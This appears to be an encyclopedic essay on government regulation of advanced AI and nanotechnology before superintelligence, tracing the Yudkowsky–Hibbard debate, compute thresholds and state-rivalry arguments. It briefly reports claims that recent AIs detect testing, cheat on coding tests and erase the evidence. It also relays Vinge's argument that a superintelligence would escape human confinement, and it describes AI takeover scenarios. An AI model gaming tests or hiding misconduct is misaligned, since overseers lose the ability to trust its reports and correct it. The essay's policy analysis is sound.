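# Government control of advanced AI and nanotechnology before superintelligence: whether it would come in time, and the case for early state involvement

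## The question and the terms it uses

People who expect machines to become more intelligent than humans debate whether governments would use law and force to restrain advanced artificial intelligence (AI) and nanotechnology before that happens, and whether governments should step in early. The debate began in the late 1990s in a few mailing lists and self-published papers.

In May 2003, on one of those lists, Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence (now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute), challenged supporters of regulation to name a single rule, detailed enough to enforce, that would make the arrival of superhuman AI safer. The Wisconsin computer scientist Bill Hibbard (2003) replied with a proposal in *SIAI's flawed friendliness analysis*. He admitted that enforcing it would be hard, but wrote that enforcement was "only necessary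 until the singularity", when it would become the concern of the new and "hopefully safe" intelligences.

Hibbard's remark implies that governments need working controls before machines pass human level, but don't need a plan for the centuries afterwards. Their ability to put those controls in place depends on how much warning they get, and whether that would be enough depends on who or what takes over.

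### The Singularity and the takeoff

The Singularity is the creation of intelligence greater than human, after which that intelligence largely shapes events. The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge popularized the term in this sense in *Technological Singularity* (1993). He listed four routes: computers that become superhumanly intelligent, large computer networks that do so together with their users, very close links between people and machines, and biological improvement of the human mind. He said he would be surprised if it came before 2005 or after 2030. Most of the argument about government control is about the first route.

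Vinge took the core of his reasoning from the statistician I. J. Good, who pointed out in the 1960s that designing machines is an intellectual activity. A machine that was better than people at every intellectual activity would therefore also design better machines than people can, and those machines would design still better ones, possibly at shorter and shorter intervals.

Takeoff is the passage from roughly human-level AI to AI far beyond it. A fast takeoff lasts days to months, and a slow one lasts years or more. Writers divide this range differently. Yudkowsky (2001), in *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, uses "hard takeoff" only for one that takes days or hours. *Superintelligence 6*, a discussion guide to the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book on the subject, gives his three speeds as minutes to days, months or years, and decades or centuries. For governments, the difference between months and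 years probably matters most, because a legislature can often pass a law and bring it into force within a few years but hardly ever within a few weeks.

Bostrom's model of the process is a single equation. The rate at which a system's intelligence grows equals the effort that goes into improving it ("optimization power") divided by how hard it is to improve ("recalcitrance"):

dI/dt = O / R

While human engineers supply a constant effort O and the difficulty R stays the same, intelligence I rises at a steady rate. Once the system does most of the work of improving itself, O grows with I. If O = kI and R stays constant, I grows exponentially. If R rises in proportion to I because the easy improvements run out, I rises at a steady rate again. Much of the disagreement about takeoff speed is about R, which nobody can measure in advance.

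The Singularity is the point at which the first system passes human level, near the start of the takeoff. In a slow takeoff, a government might still have its courts, its police and control of the power supply for years after that. Hibbard's "until the singularity" is therefore only a rough guide to the deadline that matters, which is when a state can no longer stop the machines or the people who run them.

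### Why nanotechnology comes into it

Molecular nanotechnology is a proposed way to build products atom by atom with programmable machines, which its proponents call assemblers. It differs greatly from the nanomaterials in today's coatings and sunscreens. The engineer Eric Drexler set out the idea for a general audience in *Engines of Creation* (1986). He already saw the main danger, which is that an assembler able to build almost anything can build another assembler. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, a survey of such devices, reprints his warning that artificial "bacteria" could spread like pollen, crowd out real bacteria and turn the biosphere to dust within days.

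The speed comes from doubling. Yudkowsky cites Drexler's designs for manufacturing systems that copy themselves in less than an hour. If material and energy hold out, one machine that doubles every hour becomes about 17 million after a day and 280 trillion after two. The copying time is a design calculation, and nobody has built an assembler. Yudkowsky thought a few simple precautions would prevent accidents of this sort, and worried more about people who would build such things as weapons.

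AI and nanotechnology pose a common problem for government because a small group, or a machine acting alone, might use either to do irreversible harm. Yudkowsky called both "catalytic" technologies. Opponents of human cloning can count a ban as a success if it keeps cloning rare, but opponents of a catalytic technology would have to prevent anyone from ever developing it, since a single success could change everything. Ordinary law enforcement is a poor model because it tolerates some crime and punishes it afterwards.

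Each technology could also help produce the other. *Creating Friendly AI* estimates that a one-kilogram nanocomputer would perform 10²¹ operations a second, compared with about 10¹⁷ for a human brain. By those figures, the hardware for superhuman AI would fit on a desk. Yudkowsky supposed that an AI able to work out how proteins fold could design tiny protein machines, order the matching DNA from a commercial laboratory and have another laboratory use it to make the parts. A government that controlled only one of the two technologies would therefore leave the other as a way to develop it.

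Which technology came first also mattered. Yudkowsky called nanotechnology the "deadline" for AI because he thought a well-designed AI would help people survive nanotechnology far more than nanotechnology would help them design a safe AI. According to an entry on regulation and AI risk on the Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research, Mark Gubrud argued in 1997 that molecular nanotechnology could make countries more self-reliant and international cooperation much harder, and that advanced AI could have the same effects.

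### What comes after, and why state control is an interim matter

A post-Singularity order is whatever arrangement holds power and keeps the peace after the Singularity, whether AI systems run it, or humans, or both. An early and extreme picture of one is the "Sysop scenario" in Yudkowsky's *Creating Friendly AI*. (A sysop, or system operator, is the person in charge of a shared computer.)

The scenario begins with an AI above human level that is "Friendly", Yudkowsky's word for an AI that benefits people and does not harm them. It develops nanotechnology by the quickest available route, then builds or becomes a superintelligence, the Sysop, that serves as an operating system for all the matter in the Solar System. Everyone alive can choose either to move their mind into a computer, with a six-billionth share of the Solar System to use, or to stay on Earth. The Sysop, which Yudkowsky described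 as "a living peace treaty with the power to enforce itself", does what people ask unless the request would wrong somebody else, for example by killing them or uploading them against their will.

He had two reasons for expecting a single order. First, if every new superintelligence founds its own community, most may be harmless, but he compared the process to turning over cards until the ace of spades comes up. To take an invented figure, if each has a 1 per cent chance of being an aggressor, the chance that a hundred are all peaceful is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37 per cent, and for five hundred it is below 1 per cent. Second, if defence beats attack, aggressors cannot harm their neighbours, but nobody can reach the victims inside a community whose rulers torture them. An operating system underneath all the communities would solve both problems.

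Yudkowsky offered this as his personal opinion. He held that the AI would choose between a Sysop and a league of separate communities, and that the choice would depend on facts that people may not yet know. His critics could therefore accept the rest of his argument without accepting this picture.

State regulation of AI would become unnecessary if anything like the Sysop arrived, and a hostile superintelligence would put a stop to it. In a fast takeoff, state control would therefore end either way, so a law would only need to work until then. A ban that smuggling and cheaper computers would undermine over a century may be good enough if it only has to last fifteen years.

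The period before superintelligence is harder to call an interim if humans stay in charge afterwards. Vinge thought they could not. He asked his readers to imagine being locked in a house by captors who think a million times more slowly. A year for the prisoner would be about half a minute for the captors, and Vinge had little doubt that the prisoner would escape. Drexler, by Vinge's account, believed that people could confine superhuman machines and use their results safely. If Drexler is right, the post-Singularity order might be an existing government with a superintelligence at its disposal. Interim decisions about who may build what would then also settle who rules afterwards, so it would be misleading to call them temporary.

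### Five steps of control

Force-of-law controls are rules that a state can compel people to obey through penalties, seizure or physical force. Governments often start with promises, so the scale begins there, even though promises are not force-of-law controls.

1. Voluntary commitment: developers say how they will behave and nobody can make them do it. The Foresight Guidelines on nanotechnology, for instance, recommend that a self-replicating device encrypt its own blueprint, so that any copying error scrambles it.
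2. Duty to disclose: the law makes developers report what they are doing and leaves them free to do it, as American factories have had to report their releases of listed toxic chemicals since the 1980s.
3. Licence or audit: an outsider has to approve or inspect the work. In the milder version of Hibbard's proposal, inspectors sit inside the design teams of licensed AI projects.
4. Prohibition above a threshold: the law forbids systems beyond a certain power, which Hibbard tentatively put at 10¹⁵ operations a second for machines that learn.
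5. State ownership: the state does the work itself, as in Hibbard's stricter version, with its government project on the lines of the Manhattan Project.

Each step from the second to the fourth requires the state to know more. To enforce a duty to disclose, officials must know who the developers are. To run an audit, they need staff who can judge a design, and to enforce a prohibition, they must find people who are hiding. State ownership, the fifth step, is different because owning one laboratory does not by itself restrain any other. Hibbard's stricter version combined the fourth and fifth steps. The government would build the powerful learning machines and forbid everyone else to build them, with exemptions for mundane uses.

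Frontier AI is the most capable general-purpose AI at a given time, so a fixed legal threshold gradually stops distinguishing it from less capable AI. A national project is frontier AI development that a state owns, runs or directs, so it can include private companies under government orders.

Relinquishment lies outside the scale. It is a decision not to develop a technology, and it binds the government as well as everyone else. Bill Joy, a co-founder of Sun Microsystems, argued for it in *Wired* in 2000.

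### In time, and early

An alarming event is an incident or demonstration that convinces officials a technology is dangerous enough to act on. Hibbard imagined one in his 2003 message, in which an AI grows fast but does not immediately eliminate human governments, the public becomes frightened, and the governments react with a kind of national security war over AI. The window is the time from such an event until a state can no longer restrain the technology. The response lag is the time the state needs to notice, understand, decide, obtain legal authority and enforce. If the state waits for an alarming event, its controls come in time only if the lag is shorter than the window. Early involvement means completing at least part of these steps before an alarming event.

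The question combines a prediction about whether states would act in time with a recommendation about whether they should act early. People who agree about one often disagree about the other. Vinge predicted that progress would continue even if every government were in deadly fear of the Singularity, because the advantages of automation are so great that a ban only lets someone else get there first. In 2001, Yudkowsky took the possibility of government action more seriously and disliked it. He thought a public panic would make politicians much more likely to adopt unworkable rules. Hibbard wanted regulation, but he conceded that no plan could meet every contingency and thought aggressive enforcement would need an aggressive public movement behind it.

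The prediction affects the recommendation, but it can count for or against it. Someone who expects governments to be late may conclude that they should start sooner, or that the effort is wasted and would be better spent on the design of the AI. Yudkowsky roughly reached the second conclusion.

A government may want control so that it can stop anyone, itself included, from building something dangerous, or so that it can build the thing before a rival does. Both aims can lead to secrecy, public funding and guarded sites, so an outsider may have trouble telling them apart. For example, a government might buy the chips for one national laboratory, ban their sale abroad by law and classify the results, yet set no limit on what the laboratory may build and require no safety test before it switches a system on. This is heavy state control, but it holds back foreign developers while leaving the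 national laboratory free to work as fast as it can.

Some published proposals call for state support with little or no restraint. According to the Alignment Forum entry, the legal scholar John McGinnis argued in 2010 that the government should not try to regulate the development of general AI, partly because of the danger of an arms race between nations, and should fund research into safe AI instead. Kaushal and Nolan (2015) suggested government funding, possibly as an "AI Manhattan Project", for projects that meet particular criteria. These criteria would restrain projects slightly, since those that ignored them would get no grant, but neither proposal would stop a developer who didn't need the money.

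## The first arguments for and against regulation, 1999 to 2003

In 1999 Edwin Evans, a member of one of the mailing lists, wrote that he wouldn't object if governments banned the development of assemblers, or even the sale of atomic force microscopes, which can image and move single atoms. He reasoned that a ban could work quite well because nanotechnology takes a lot of money and organization. He also thought regulation would be harder and more dangerous the later it came, which is still one of the main arguments for early involvement.

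Yudkowsky (1999), in *Principle of Nonsuppression*, replied that a ban would leave the technology to whoever ignored it, so that Iraq rather than the United States, for example, might get nanotechnology. He also argued that an AI project forced to work in secret would lose public supervision, and outsiders could no longer correct its mistakes.

Yudkowsky also expected bans to spread from one technology to the next. He had in mind the Transtopians, a group that called conscious AI one of the biggest liabilities in its published principles and wanted research on it watched and, if necessary, curbed. Yudkowsky feared nanotechnology more and had high hopes for AI. He thought that if each camp lobbied against the technology it feared, politicians would notice both. People who asked for a "Nanotechnology Suppression Act" would get a "Comprehensive Ultratechnology Regulation Bill", and all the powerful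 technologies would end up with renegade states and criminals.

He proposed a kind of truce, in which nobody in the movement would be the first to ask for suppression. He was not sure of it, writing that he was still "running the numbers" and that if the Transtopians did get AI regulated, he might have to push for rules on nanotechnology himself.

The prediction of a single law against everything has not come true so far. The European Union's AI Act, for example, covers AI but not nanotechnology. The worry about renegade states is harder to check, because no major power has tried to ban either technology.

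### The race between AI and nanotechnology

A few months later, *The Plan to Singularity* (Yudkowsky 2000) proposed building a "seed AI" by 2010, and preferably by 2005. A seed AI is a program that starts out less intelligent than a person but can redesign itself. Yudkowsky set the dates as deadlines and did not claim that they were the most likely ones. He thought nanotechnology was the technology most likely to wipe out humanity, and he wanted a superhuman AI in place before armies had nanotechnology.

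If nanotechnology came first anyway, his top priority was to keep some people alive, probably in self-sustaining stations in space. He also wanted a crude seed AI designed in advance to run on the enormously powerful computers that nanotechnology should make possible. The Singularity could then follow soon after the first such computer was built.

In the plan, Yudkowsky judges a policy by how far it shifts the probabilities of good and bad outcomes. In his illustration, one action leaves a 30 per cent chance of nanotechnological war and a 50 per cent chance of a Singularity, while another leaves a 20 per cent chance of war and a 45 per cent chance of a Singularity. Suppose a Singularity has a value of V, a war has a value of −D and anything else counts as zero. The second action is better if 0.45V − 0.2D is greater than 0.5V − 0.3D, that is, if D is more than half of V. By this reasoning,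 a ban on nanotechnology that slowed AI slightly could be well worth having. Yudkowsky objected that the ban would not lower the risk of war.

*Creating Friendly AI* (2001) adds an argument against almost any delay, based on growing computing power. The more computing power people have, the less skill they need to build an AI, but the skill they need to make it Friendly stays about the same because it depends on understanding rather than hardware. As long as building an AI is the harder task, anyone who can do it can probably make it safe as well. Once building becomes the easier task, mediocre teams can produce AIs that they can't make safe, and with enough computing power somebody may produce one by accident. Yudkowsky believed that in 2001 building an AI was still the harder task. A law that slowed researchers while chips kept improving would make it more likely that the first AI came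 from a team unable to make it safe.

This argument has two weak points. Yudkowsky expected his own theory of Friendliness to improve with time and experience, so delay would have some benefit that the argument leaves out. The argument also assumes that a state can hold back AI researchers but not chips. If a law could hold back chips too, the case for hurrying would mostly disappear.

In *The Plan to Singularity*, Yudkowsky thought a complete and enforceable American ban on AI research was unlikely unless the Singularity became a major public issue. Bans on government funding and rules forcing developers to disclose their work seemed more likely to him. He advised supporters to be ready to oppose or avoid regulation. He soon declared much of the document obsolete because, after the Singularity Institute started in July 2000, he hoped a small private team could achieve the plan's goal.

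### The case against regulation in *Creating Friendly AI*

The 2001 book sets out the full argument against regulation, starting with the kind of rule a legislature would choose. Every proposal Yudkowsky had heard would have made some feature of the AI "unbreakable" or "nontamperable", like the laws robots must obey in Isaac Asimov's stories. He thought this was wrong because an AI that wants to get round its rules is already a failure. He wanted an AI that treats its programmers' instructions as evidence of what they mean, so that it can correct their mistakes. A committee worried about rebellious robots would see that freedom as a loophole and close it.

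He argued that there was already some protection without a law, because the most advanced projects would have the brightest researchers, who were also the most likely to solve the safety problem. A review board would help only if at least one leading project was less competent than the board, and it would force its ideas on all the others.

Another passage of the same book weakens this argument. Yudkowsky wrote that with extremely abundant computing power, crude methods such as simulated evolution would catch up with careful design, and a project that skipped the safety work would finish first. He thought humanity might survive ten competing first-rank projects, "but not a hundred". With a hundred projects, at least one would quite likely be less competent than the board.

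Yudkowsky's next premise was that some requirements are harder to verify than others. An inspector can check fairly easily whether a self-replicating device encrypts its blueprint, as the Foresight Guidelines recommend, and with more trouble could check parts of an AI's design. But he didn't see how anyone could check whether the programmers had deceived themselves when they explained their wishes to the AI. He compared regulating this to passing a law that requires programmers to write modular code, which means code in self-contained parts. People who didn't understand the idea would write code that only looked modular. He concluded that no law could both let a court verify obedience objectively and guarantee that those who obeyed would build a Friendly AI. He preferred informal pressure from people who were free to judge each project as a whole.

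Yudkowsky's 2001 test requires a guarantee, which is a very high standard. A law that halved the risk of a disastrous AI would fail it. Most people want building codes even though the codes don't guarantee that a house will stand.

Yudkowsky was harsher about relinquishment. Joy had written that "we" must give up these technologies, and Yudkowsky answered that humanity had no such unity. If it could agree not to develop AI, it could end world hunger far more easily. At best, the United States and most other countries would adopt a ban. As computers kept improving, AI would come within reach of countries outside the ban, then of smaller groups, and eventually of "a lone hacker in a basement". He argued that anyone who claimed to be able to stop progress in chips should first prove it by ridding the planet of nuclear weapons, which have hardly any civilian uses. He also thought a failed ban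 would do harm by hiding the research from the public, stopping safety ideas from spreading, and giving the lead to the people least likely to care about safety.

He recommended "selective support", which means choosing the technology you prefer and speeding up its development. Its attraction was that it works on any scale. A donor to a Friendly AI project helps a little from the first day, while supporters of a law achieve nothing until they have enough political power to pass it.

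### Hibbard's draft law

The 2003 dispute began when *Critique of the SIAI Guidelines on Friendly AI* (Hibbard, 2003) accused the Singularity Institute of ignoring the political process. Yudkowsky responded with his challenge to name one enforceable regulation. This time he asked only for a rule that would improve the chances of a safe Singularity, which is much easier than guaranteeing one. Hibbard answered within three days and admitted that he had no practical experience of politics or law enforcement.

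Hibbard's draft covered any machine that learns, meaning that its responses change over time, and that can perform at least N operations a second. He guessed that N should be about 10¹⁵, enough for most ordinary uses but too little for an intelligence far above the human level. Most weather models don't learn, so they would be exempt at any speed. A machine covered by the draft had to have human happiness as its only initial "reinforcement value", the quantity it learns to increase. Experts on human behaviour would train a program to recognize happiness in faces, voices and body language.

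Yudkowsky immediately attacked the happiness clause. He wrote, in a passage Hibbard quoted in his next message, that "quintillions of tiny little micromachined mannequins" would satisfy it. He argued that the machine would appear to work until it had the power to replace people with smiling dolls, and that by the time anyone saw the mistake it would be too late.

The objection illustrates Yudkowsky's point about courts. A judge could establish that a machine had the reward the law prescribed, and the machine could obey the law and still kill everyone. But the objection affects only half of the draft. Without the happiness clause, Hibbard's draft would still limit powerful learning machines, and an official can enforce a limit without knowing what a safe design looks like.

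Most of the reply dealt with enforcing that limit. Designers in the licensed projects of Hibbard's milder version would have to convince the inspectors working alongside them. The National Academies of Engineering and Science would oversee the review of every design, including the government's own. He expected the government project's huge resources to draw talented designers away from illegal work.

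To catch the rest, Hibbard proposed controlling the supply of chips, since chip factories are far less common than chips. The computer industry was then discussing security hardware that could enforce copyright in every chip. Hibbard opposed that scheme but proposed a similar mechanism for chips above a thousandth or a ten-thousandth of N. It would detect when many of them were working closely together on one problem and shut them down unless they had an inspection certificate. Alternatively, the law could restrict the most powerful chips to certified computing centres. Police would also use informers, since a project of this size needs many people, some of whom might take bribes or fall out with colleagues. International treaties would prohibit military use of learning machines above the limit and create inspection bodies like the International Atomic Energy Agency.

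Hibbard cared more about his last argument, about consent. He expected some rich and powerful institution to create the Singularity, and expected the machine's values to reflect that institution's. He concluded that the only safe choice was a democratic government, backed by an aggressive public movement like the consumer and environmental movements. He added that people resist changes forced on them.

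Yudkowsky (2003) replied scathingly that democracy has no divine right and does not make anyone infallible, and that Congress was dangerous because it could not understand how little it knew. On *SIAI critique*, his index page for the debate, Hibbard called this contempt for the general public and said it reminded him of arguing with Marxists in the 1960s and 1970s.

Hibbard was mostly asking who has the right to decide, while Yudkowsky was mostly asking who is competent to. Voters may be entitled to make a choice but get the engineering wrong, and engineering skill doesn't entitle anyone to choose for everybody else. Yudkowsky's earlier plan had dealt with this problem by denying that the question was political. He wanted to leave the decision to the engineers and keep it away even from the board of his own institute.

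Hibbard returned to the practical gap this left three years later. In *a question for Eliezer Yudkowsky*, Hibbard (2006) asked how anyone would enforce a Friendly design without a government, and whether the institute intended to build AI before everybody else and take over the world before governments had time to react. The question was fair, because selective support can put a careful project ahead but does nothing about a careless one that catches up.

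### How a threshold ages

Hibbard's limit looked generous in 2003. He gave Japan's Earth Simulator, a supercomputer that performed about 4 × 10¹³ operations a second, as an example of where machine intelligence might first appear. The table compares the limit with other machines, but only roughly, because they do different kinds of operation. The figure for the 2001 chip comes from Yudkowsky. The figure for the H100 comes from Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, and is the chip's peak rate for the 16-bit arithmetic common in AI training.

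| Machine | Operations per second | Compared with Hibbard's limit |
|---|---|---|
| One chip, March 2001 | 10⁹ | one millionth |
| Earth Simulator, 2003 | 4 × 10¹³ | one twenty-fifth |
| One Nvidia H100 chip, 2022 | about 10¹⁵ | about equal |
| A cluster able to perform 10²⁵ operations in 100 days | about 1.2 × 10¹⁸ | about 1,200 times |

A single data-centre chip can now reach the limit of 10¹⁵ operations a second, which would have taken a million chips in 2001, and newer chips go well past it. Yudkowsky wrote in 2001 that chips doubled in power every couple of years. Going from 10⁹ to 10¹⁵ takes about twenty doublings, so a regulator who trusted that rate would have expected one chip to reach the limit around 2041. It happened about two decades earlier, partly because AI chips carry out many low-precision calculations at once. Hibbard's allowance for home users became outdated even sooner.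 He thought 10¹² operations a second would be plenty for pictures and sound, but a PlayStation 5 manages about ten times that.

The EU's AI Act counts total operations instead of operations per second. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. A machine running at Hibbard's limit of 10¹⁵ operations per second would need 10²⁵ / 10¹⁵ = 10¹⁰ seconds, or about 317 years, to perform that many. Developers want to finish in months, so they need machines hundreds or thousands of times faster than his limit. If his rule were in force today, it would cover all the models above the EU's threshold, along with any small company that owned one good server and ran learning software on it.

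A limit on total operations stays useful longer than a limit on speed, because faster chips don't by themselves use more operations, though they do make the limit cheaper to reach. Better algorithms weaken both kinds of limit, since they let developers get the same ability from fewer operations. Hibbard anticipated this problem, and one of his "wild cards" was a project that reached human-level intelligence with only 10¹¹ operations a second.

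A regulator therefore has reason to raise N as hardware gets faster, so that the law doesn't burden ordinary users, and to lower it as algorithms improve. Hibbard provided for case-by-case exemptions and wrote that strategy must be adaptable, but his draft doesn't say who would change N or how.

### How the premises held up

Hibbard was right about the size of the projects. He thought machine intelligence would almost certainly appear first in facilities like the Earth Simulator, which the authorities could find by the resources and people they use. In *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction*, Yudkowsky (2026) now likewise describes the largest AIs as depending on hugely expensive specialized chips and giant data centres. No lone hacker has built a frontier system. One may still be able to copy such a system some years later, but the first developer matters most when a single success could change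 everything.

The fear that legislators would write Asimov's laws into statute also looks exaggerated. The EU's threshold is a count of operations and does not prescribe how an AI should think. Laws of this sort hardly enforce any theory of safety, so they avoid enforcing a bad one. But a company can comply with them and still build something dangerous, as Yudkowsky said in 2001.

By his own account, his trust in the best researchers has held up worst. In 2026 he wrote that the founders of AI companies and their investors "have been selected to be blind to difficulties". He considers the field immature, and cites as evidence Elon Musk's plan for a superintelligence that values truth and keeps people alive because they are useful for producing truth. If the leading projects are overconfident, their lead offers no protection, which removes the main argument for leaving them alone.

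People still disagree about whether anyone can verify that an AI is safe. In one respect the problem is worse than in 2001, when Yudkowsky assumed that programmers would design an AI's goals. Developers now write a fairly small program that adjusts hundreds of billions of numbers until the system behaves as they want, and nobody can read its goals from the numbers. Developers can test the system instead, but *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* claims that the latest AIs usually detect when someone is testing them and may hide misconduct, for example by cheating on a coding test and then removing the evidence.

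A supporter of licences could reply that inspectors need only enough evidence to reject the worst designs, not proof. That may be good enough when people can survive a system's failure and learn from it, but it is much less convincing when a failure might leave no chance to try again. Hibbard put the burden of proof on the designers, so if no test can meet that burden, his licensing scheme would amount to a ban.

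### Yudkowsky's reversal

As late as 2006, Hibbard (2006), in *the Singularity Summit and regulation of AI*, described Yudkowsky as very clear about the dangers of AI and equally clear in his contempt for any regulation. By 2023 Yudkowsky had publicly reversed his position. In *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough*, an essay for *TIME*, Yudkowsky (2023) called for multinational agreements, the tracking of every graphics processor sold and no exceptions for governments or militaries, whereas Hibbard's strict version had made an exception for a government project.

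In the 2026 essay, Yudkowsky calls for a law against any further increase in the capabilities of general AI. A treaty would gather the specialized chips into a limited number of data centres and allow their use only under international supervision. If a country defied it and diplomacy failed, the signatories would destroy its data centre with conventional weapons. He applies this even to North Korea, which he says has about 50 nuclear bombs. He now supports backing a ban with force because of rogue states, although in 1999 the prospect of Iraq with nanotechnology was his reason not to ask for one.

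He has also changed his mind about politicians. Some of them asked him about a proposed national ban on new data centres, and he told them that a superintelligence could kill people just as easily from another country. They later added a provision against exporting the chips to countries without similar rules. He concluded that politicians can be a lot more sensible than libertarian writing had led him to believe. This single anecdote about a proposal doesn't show that a legislature would pass a workable law, let alone in time.

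In 2001 he cited the failure to abolish nuclear weapons as proof that humanity could not act as one. In 2026 he uses nuclear weapons to argue the opposite, pointing out that the United States and the Soviet Union cooperated against their spread despite hating each other. He is right about both facts, but limiting the number of nuclear states is a much weaker achievement than abolishing the weapons. His treaty has to achieve more than limits on nuclear weapons have, because a single superintelligence anywhere would defeat it.

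He still holds that controlling a technology of this kind achieves nothing unless the control applies everywhere, and that one person's restraint makes little difference because somebody else will take over the work. He used to recommend selective support because small efforts brought small benefits. He now says that shutting down 5 per cent of AI research would only delay everyone's death slightly, rather than save 5 per cent of the people.

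He also does not trust officials to recognize a safe superintelligence, and he offers neither a list of approved designs nor a licence for careful companies. In 2001 he believed that nobody could certify such a machine, and concluded that the state should leave the researchers alone. He still believes this, but now wants the state to stop them.

Yudkowsky's new position depends mainly on controlling chips. His 2001 argument against delay assumed that computing power would keep growing whatever governments did. That assumption would no longer hold under a treaty that controlled chips. But while Hibbard needed his controls to last only until a safe AI took over, Yudkowsky's ban would presumably have to last until people learn how to build a superintelligence safely. Meanwhile, better algorithms would keep reducing the number of chips that a violator needs to hide.

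## What the incentives of states suggest

Yudkowsky's treaty would need governments that want to stop AI, and many writers have tried to predict what governments will want based on the interests of states. Some expect governments to take control of advanced AI because it will be too powerful to leave to companies. Others expect them to let development continue because they fear that a rival will build it first. Both predictions can come true at once, since a government can take control of AI and let its development continue.

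### The national-security argument

The argument that states will step in has three premises. Advanced AI will become a visible source of military and economic power. States do not leave that kind of power in private hands. Security officials will notice it before legislators do, so a state can begin to act before its legislature is interested.

In *International Cooperation vs. AI Arms Race* (2013), Brian Tomasik thought the armed forces of powerful countries would have to be very naive to let private AI research go on indefinitely. He expected the US military to confiscate the project from Google or Facebook at some point, unless it was already secretly ahead of them. He allowed three exceptions: the AI might improve too fast for anyone to see it coming, the developers might stay hidden, or they might move to a country where nobody could take the project from them. The exception for speed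 still stands, but hiding has become much harder since 2013 because frontier AI now depends on giant data centres.

The premise about power depends heavily on the word "visible". An AI that could win a war won't affect policy if nobody in government believes it could. In *IV. The Project*, a chapter of his essay series *Situational Awareness*, Leopold Aschenbrenner (2024) expected belief to spread as revenues soared, software agents started to take over office work, and then a terrifying demonstration occurred, such as an AI helping a novice make a bioweapon or hacking critical systems by itself. Aschenbrenner had worked at OpenAI and, as Axios (2024) noted in *Leopold Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness"*, he invests in AI, so he has a financial interest in his forecast.

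He also argues that states won't leave such power to companies. He compares a start-up in charge of superintelligence to Uber improvising the atomic bomb, and thinks officials will find it absurd that a chief executive might command the most powerful weapon in the world. *The End of the Foundation Model Era* (2026) argues more generally that governments have taken authority, "in national security applications", over every technology with both civilian and military uses that materially changed the power of states.

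The quoted words weaken the rule a good deal. One of the paper's examples is telecommunications. Private companies built the networks, and governments then regulated them and required access for security purposes. A government could have the same authority over military uses of AI while companies remained free to develop new models. Aschenbrenner doesn't insist on nationalization either. He thinks the relationship might resemble the Pentagon's with Boeing, or that the AI companies might "voluntarily" merge into a joint venture with the state.

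A state that wanted control could get some of it without a new law. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, a research agenda from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), Barnett and Scher (2025) mention Title I of the Defense Production Act as one legal route by which an American national project might absorb private ones. Officials could also start informally by asking a company to keep them up to date on its progress. Few companies would refuse if export-control law and the threat of something worse backed the request. This would shorten the response lag, because obtaining legal authority is one of its slower parts.

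The premise about security officials has the least support. Tomasik thought that the US government as a whole was slow and incompetent with computers, but that the National Security Agency and DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, were at the cutting edge. The armed forces have shown small signs of early attention. For example, an army major submitted a master's thesis on superintelligence as a military revolution to the Army's Command and General Staff College (*Singularity Race*, Hopkins, 2022). But according to *Strong Artificial Intelligence*, an article from Marine Corps University Press, strategists and military experts were until recently laughing at AI futurists along with everybody else.

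People whose job is to watch the balance of power could still plausibly notice a new source of power before legislators do. But they would probably see it first as a weapon, and people who discover a powerful weapon usually want to have it before they want to limit it.

### Aschenbrenner's forecast so far

Unlike most writers who make the national-security argument, Aschenbrenner gave dates. He expected the mood in Washington to turn sombre around 2026 or 2027, and some form of government project to be under way by 2027 or 2028 to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI at about the human level across most tasks. A few hundred researchers would move to a secure site, and Congress would appropriate trillions of dollars for chips and power. He presented this mainly as a prediction, although he also thought a government project was the only sane option.

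He thought the government would be "incredibly late and hamfisted", as it had been with the atomic bomb and with Covid. On his account, the state does very little for a long time and then a great deal at once. In March 2020, as he remembered it, officials dismissed the danger and then, within weeks, shut the country down and spent more than a tenth of its annual output.

By early October 2026, one of his triggers had arguably occurred, as OpenAI and Anthropic had reported that their AI agents had hacked into other companies' systems. The state's response has been much weaker than he predicted. Companies agreed to voluntary standards, and President Trump then set up a body to coordinate federal policy and keep America in the lead (Hindustan Times, 2026, *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force*). The Director of National Intelligence heads it (Carter,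 2026, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*), which fits the premise about security officials, but it has no statutory authority (Stan, 2026, *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force*).

The laboratories have not merged. Tomasik had cited Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, as expecting governments to outspend any private company once they got serious. More recently, according to Futurism's *Insiders Afraid the Government Will Nationalize the AI Industry*, Altman said he had long thought a government project might be better, but that nationalization didn't seem very likely "on the current trajectory". Aschenbrenner's dates run to 2028, so it is too early to call him wrong. So far he has been more right about officials' interest in AI than about their readiness to take it over.

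### The rivalry argument

The main argument against restraint is Vinge's, that a ban only lets someone else get there first. Tomasik quotes a military version of it from a footnote in the philosopher David Chalmers's 2010 paper, *The Singularity: A Philosophical Analysis*. Chalmers had discussed the subject with cadets and staff at West Point, the US Army's academy. They considered whether the military or another branch of government might try to prevent the creation of human-level or superhuman AI because of the risk of an intelligence explosion. The consensus was that the government would not, since prevention would only make it more likely that a foreign power built it first. Chalmers took this to imply that the US government would see superhuman AI as a risk, but Chinese superhuman AI as a far greater one.

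Chalmers was reporting what his audience thought, though people sometimes repeat this as his own forecast. It was one conversation at one academy, with people who didn't set policy. It is useful evidence because the argument came so naturally to officers and future officers, years before AI was a political issue. By 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, was making a similar argument. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) quotes its call for a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI.

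The economist James Miller compared the situation to the prisoner's dilemma, a standard puzzle in game theory. Suppose two countries can each race or hold back, and each scores the outcomes from 4 (best) to 1 (worst):

- it races alone: 4
- both hold back: 3
- both race: 2
- it holds back alone: 1

If the other country holds back, a country gets 4 by racing and 3 by holding back. If the other country races, it gets 2 by racing and 1 by holding back. Each country therefore races whatever it expects the other to do, and both end up with 2 when they could have had 3 by both holding back.

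This result depends on racing alone being worth 4. Suppose leaders believed that a rushed superintelligence would probably kill everyone, including its builders. Racing alone might then be worth 1, and a country would do better to hold back as long as its rival did too. The countries would no longer be in a prisoner's dilemma. They would still need a way to check on each other, but neither would want to race while the other held back. The rivalry argument therefore assumes that leaders see superintelligence as a prize the winner can control.

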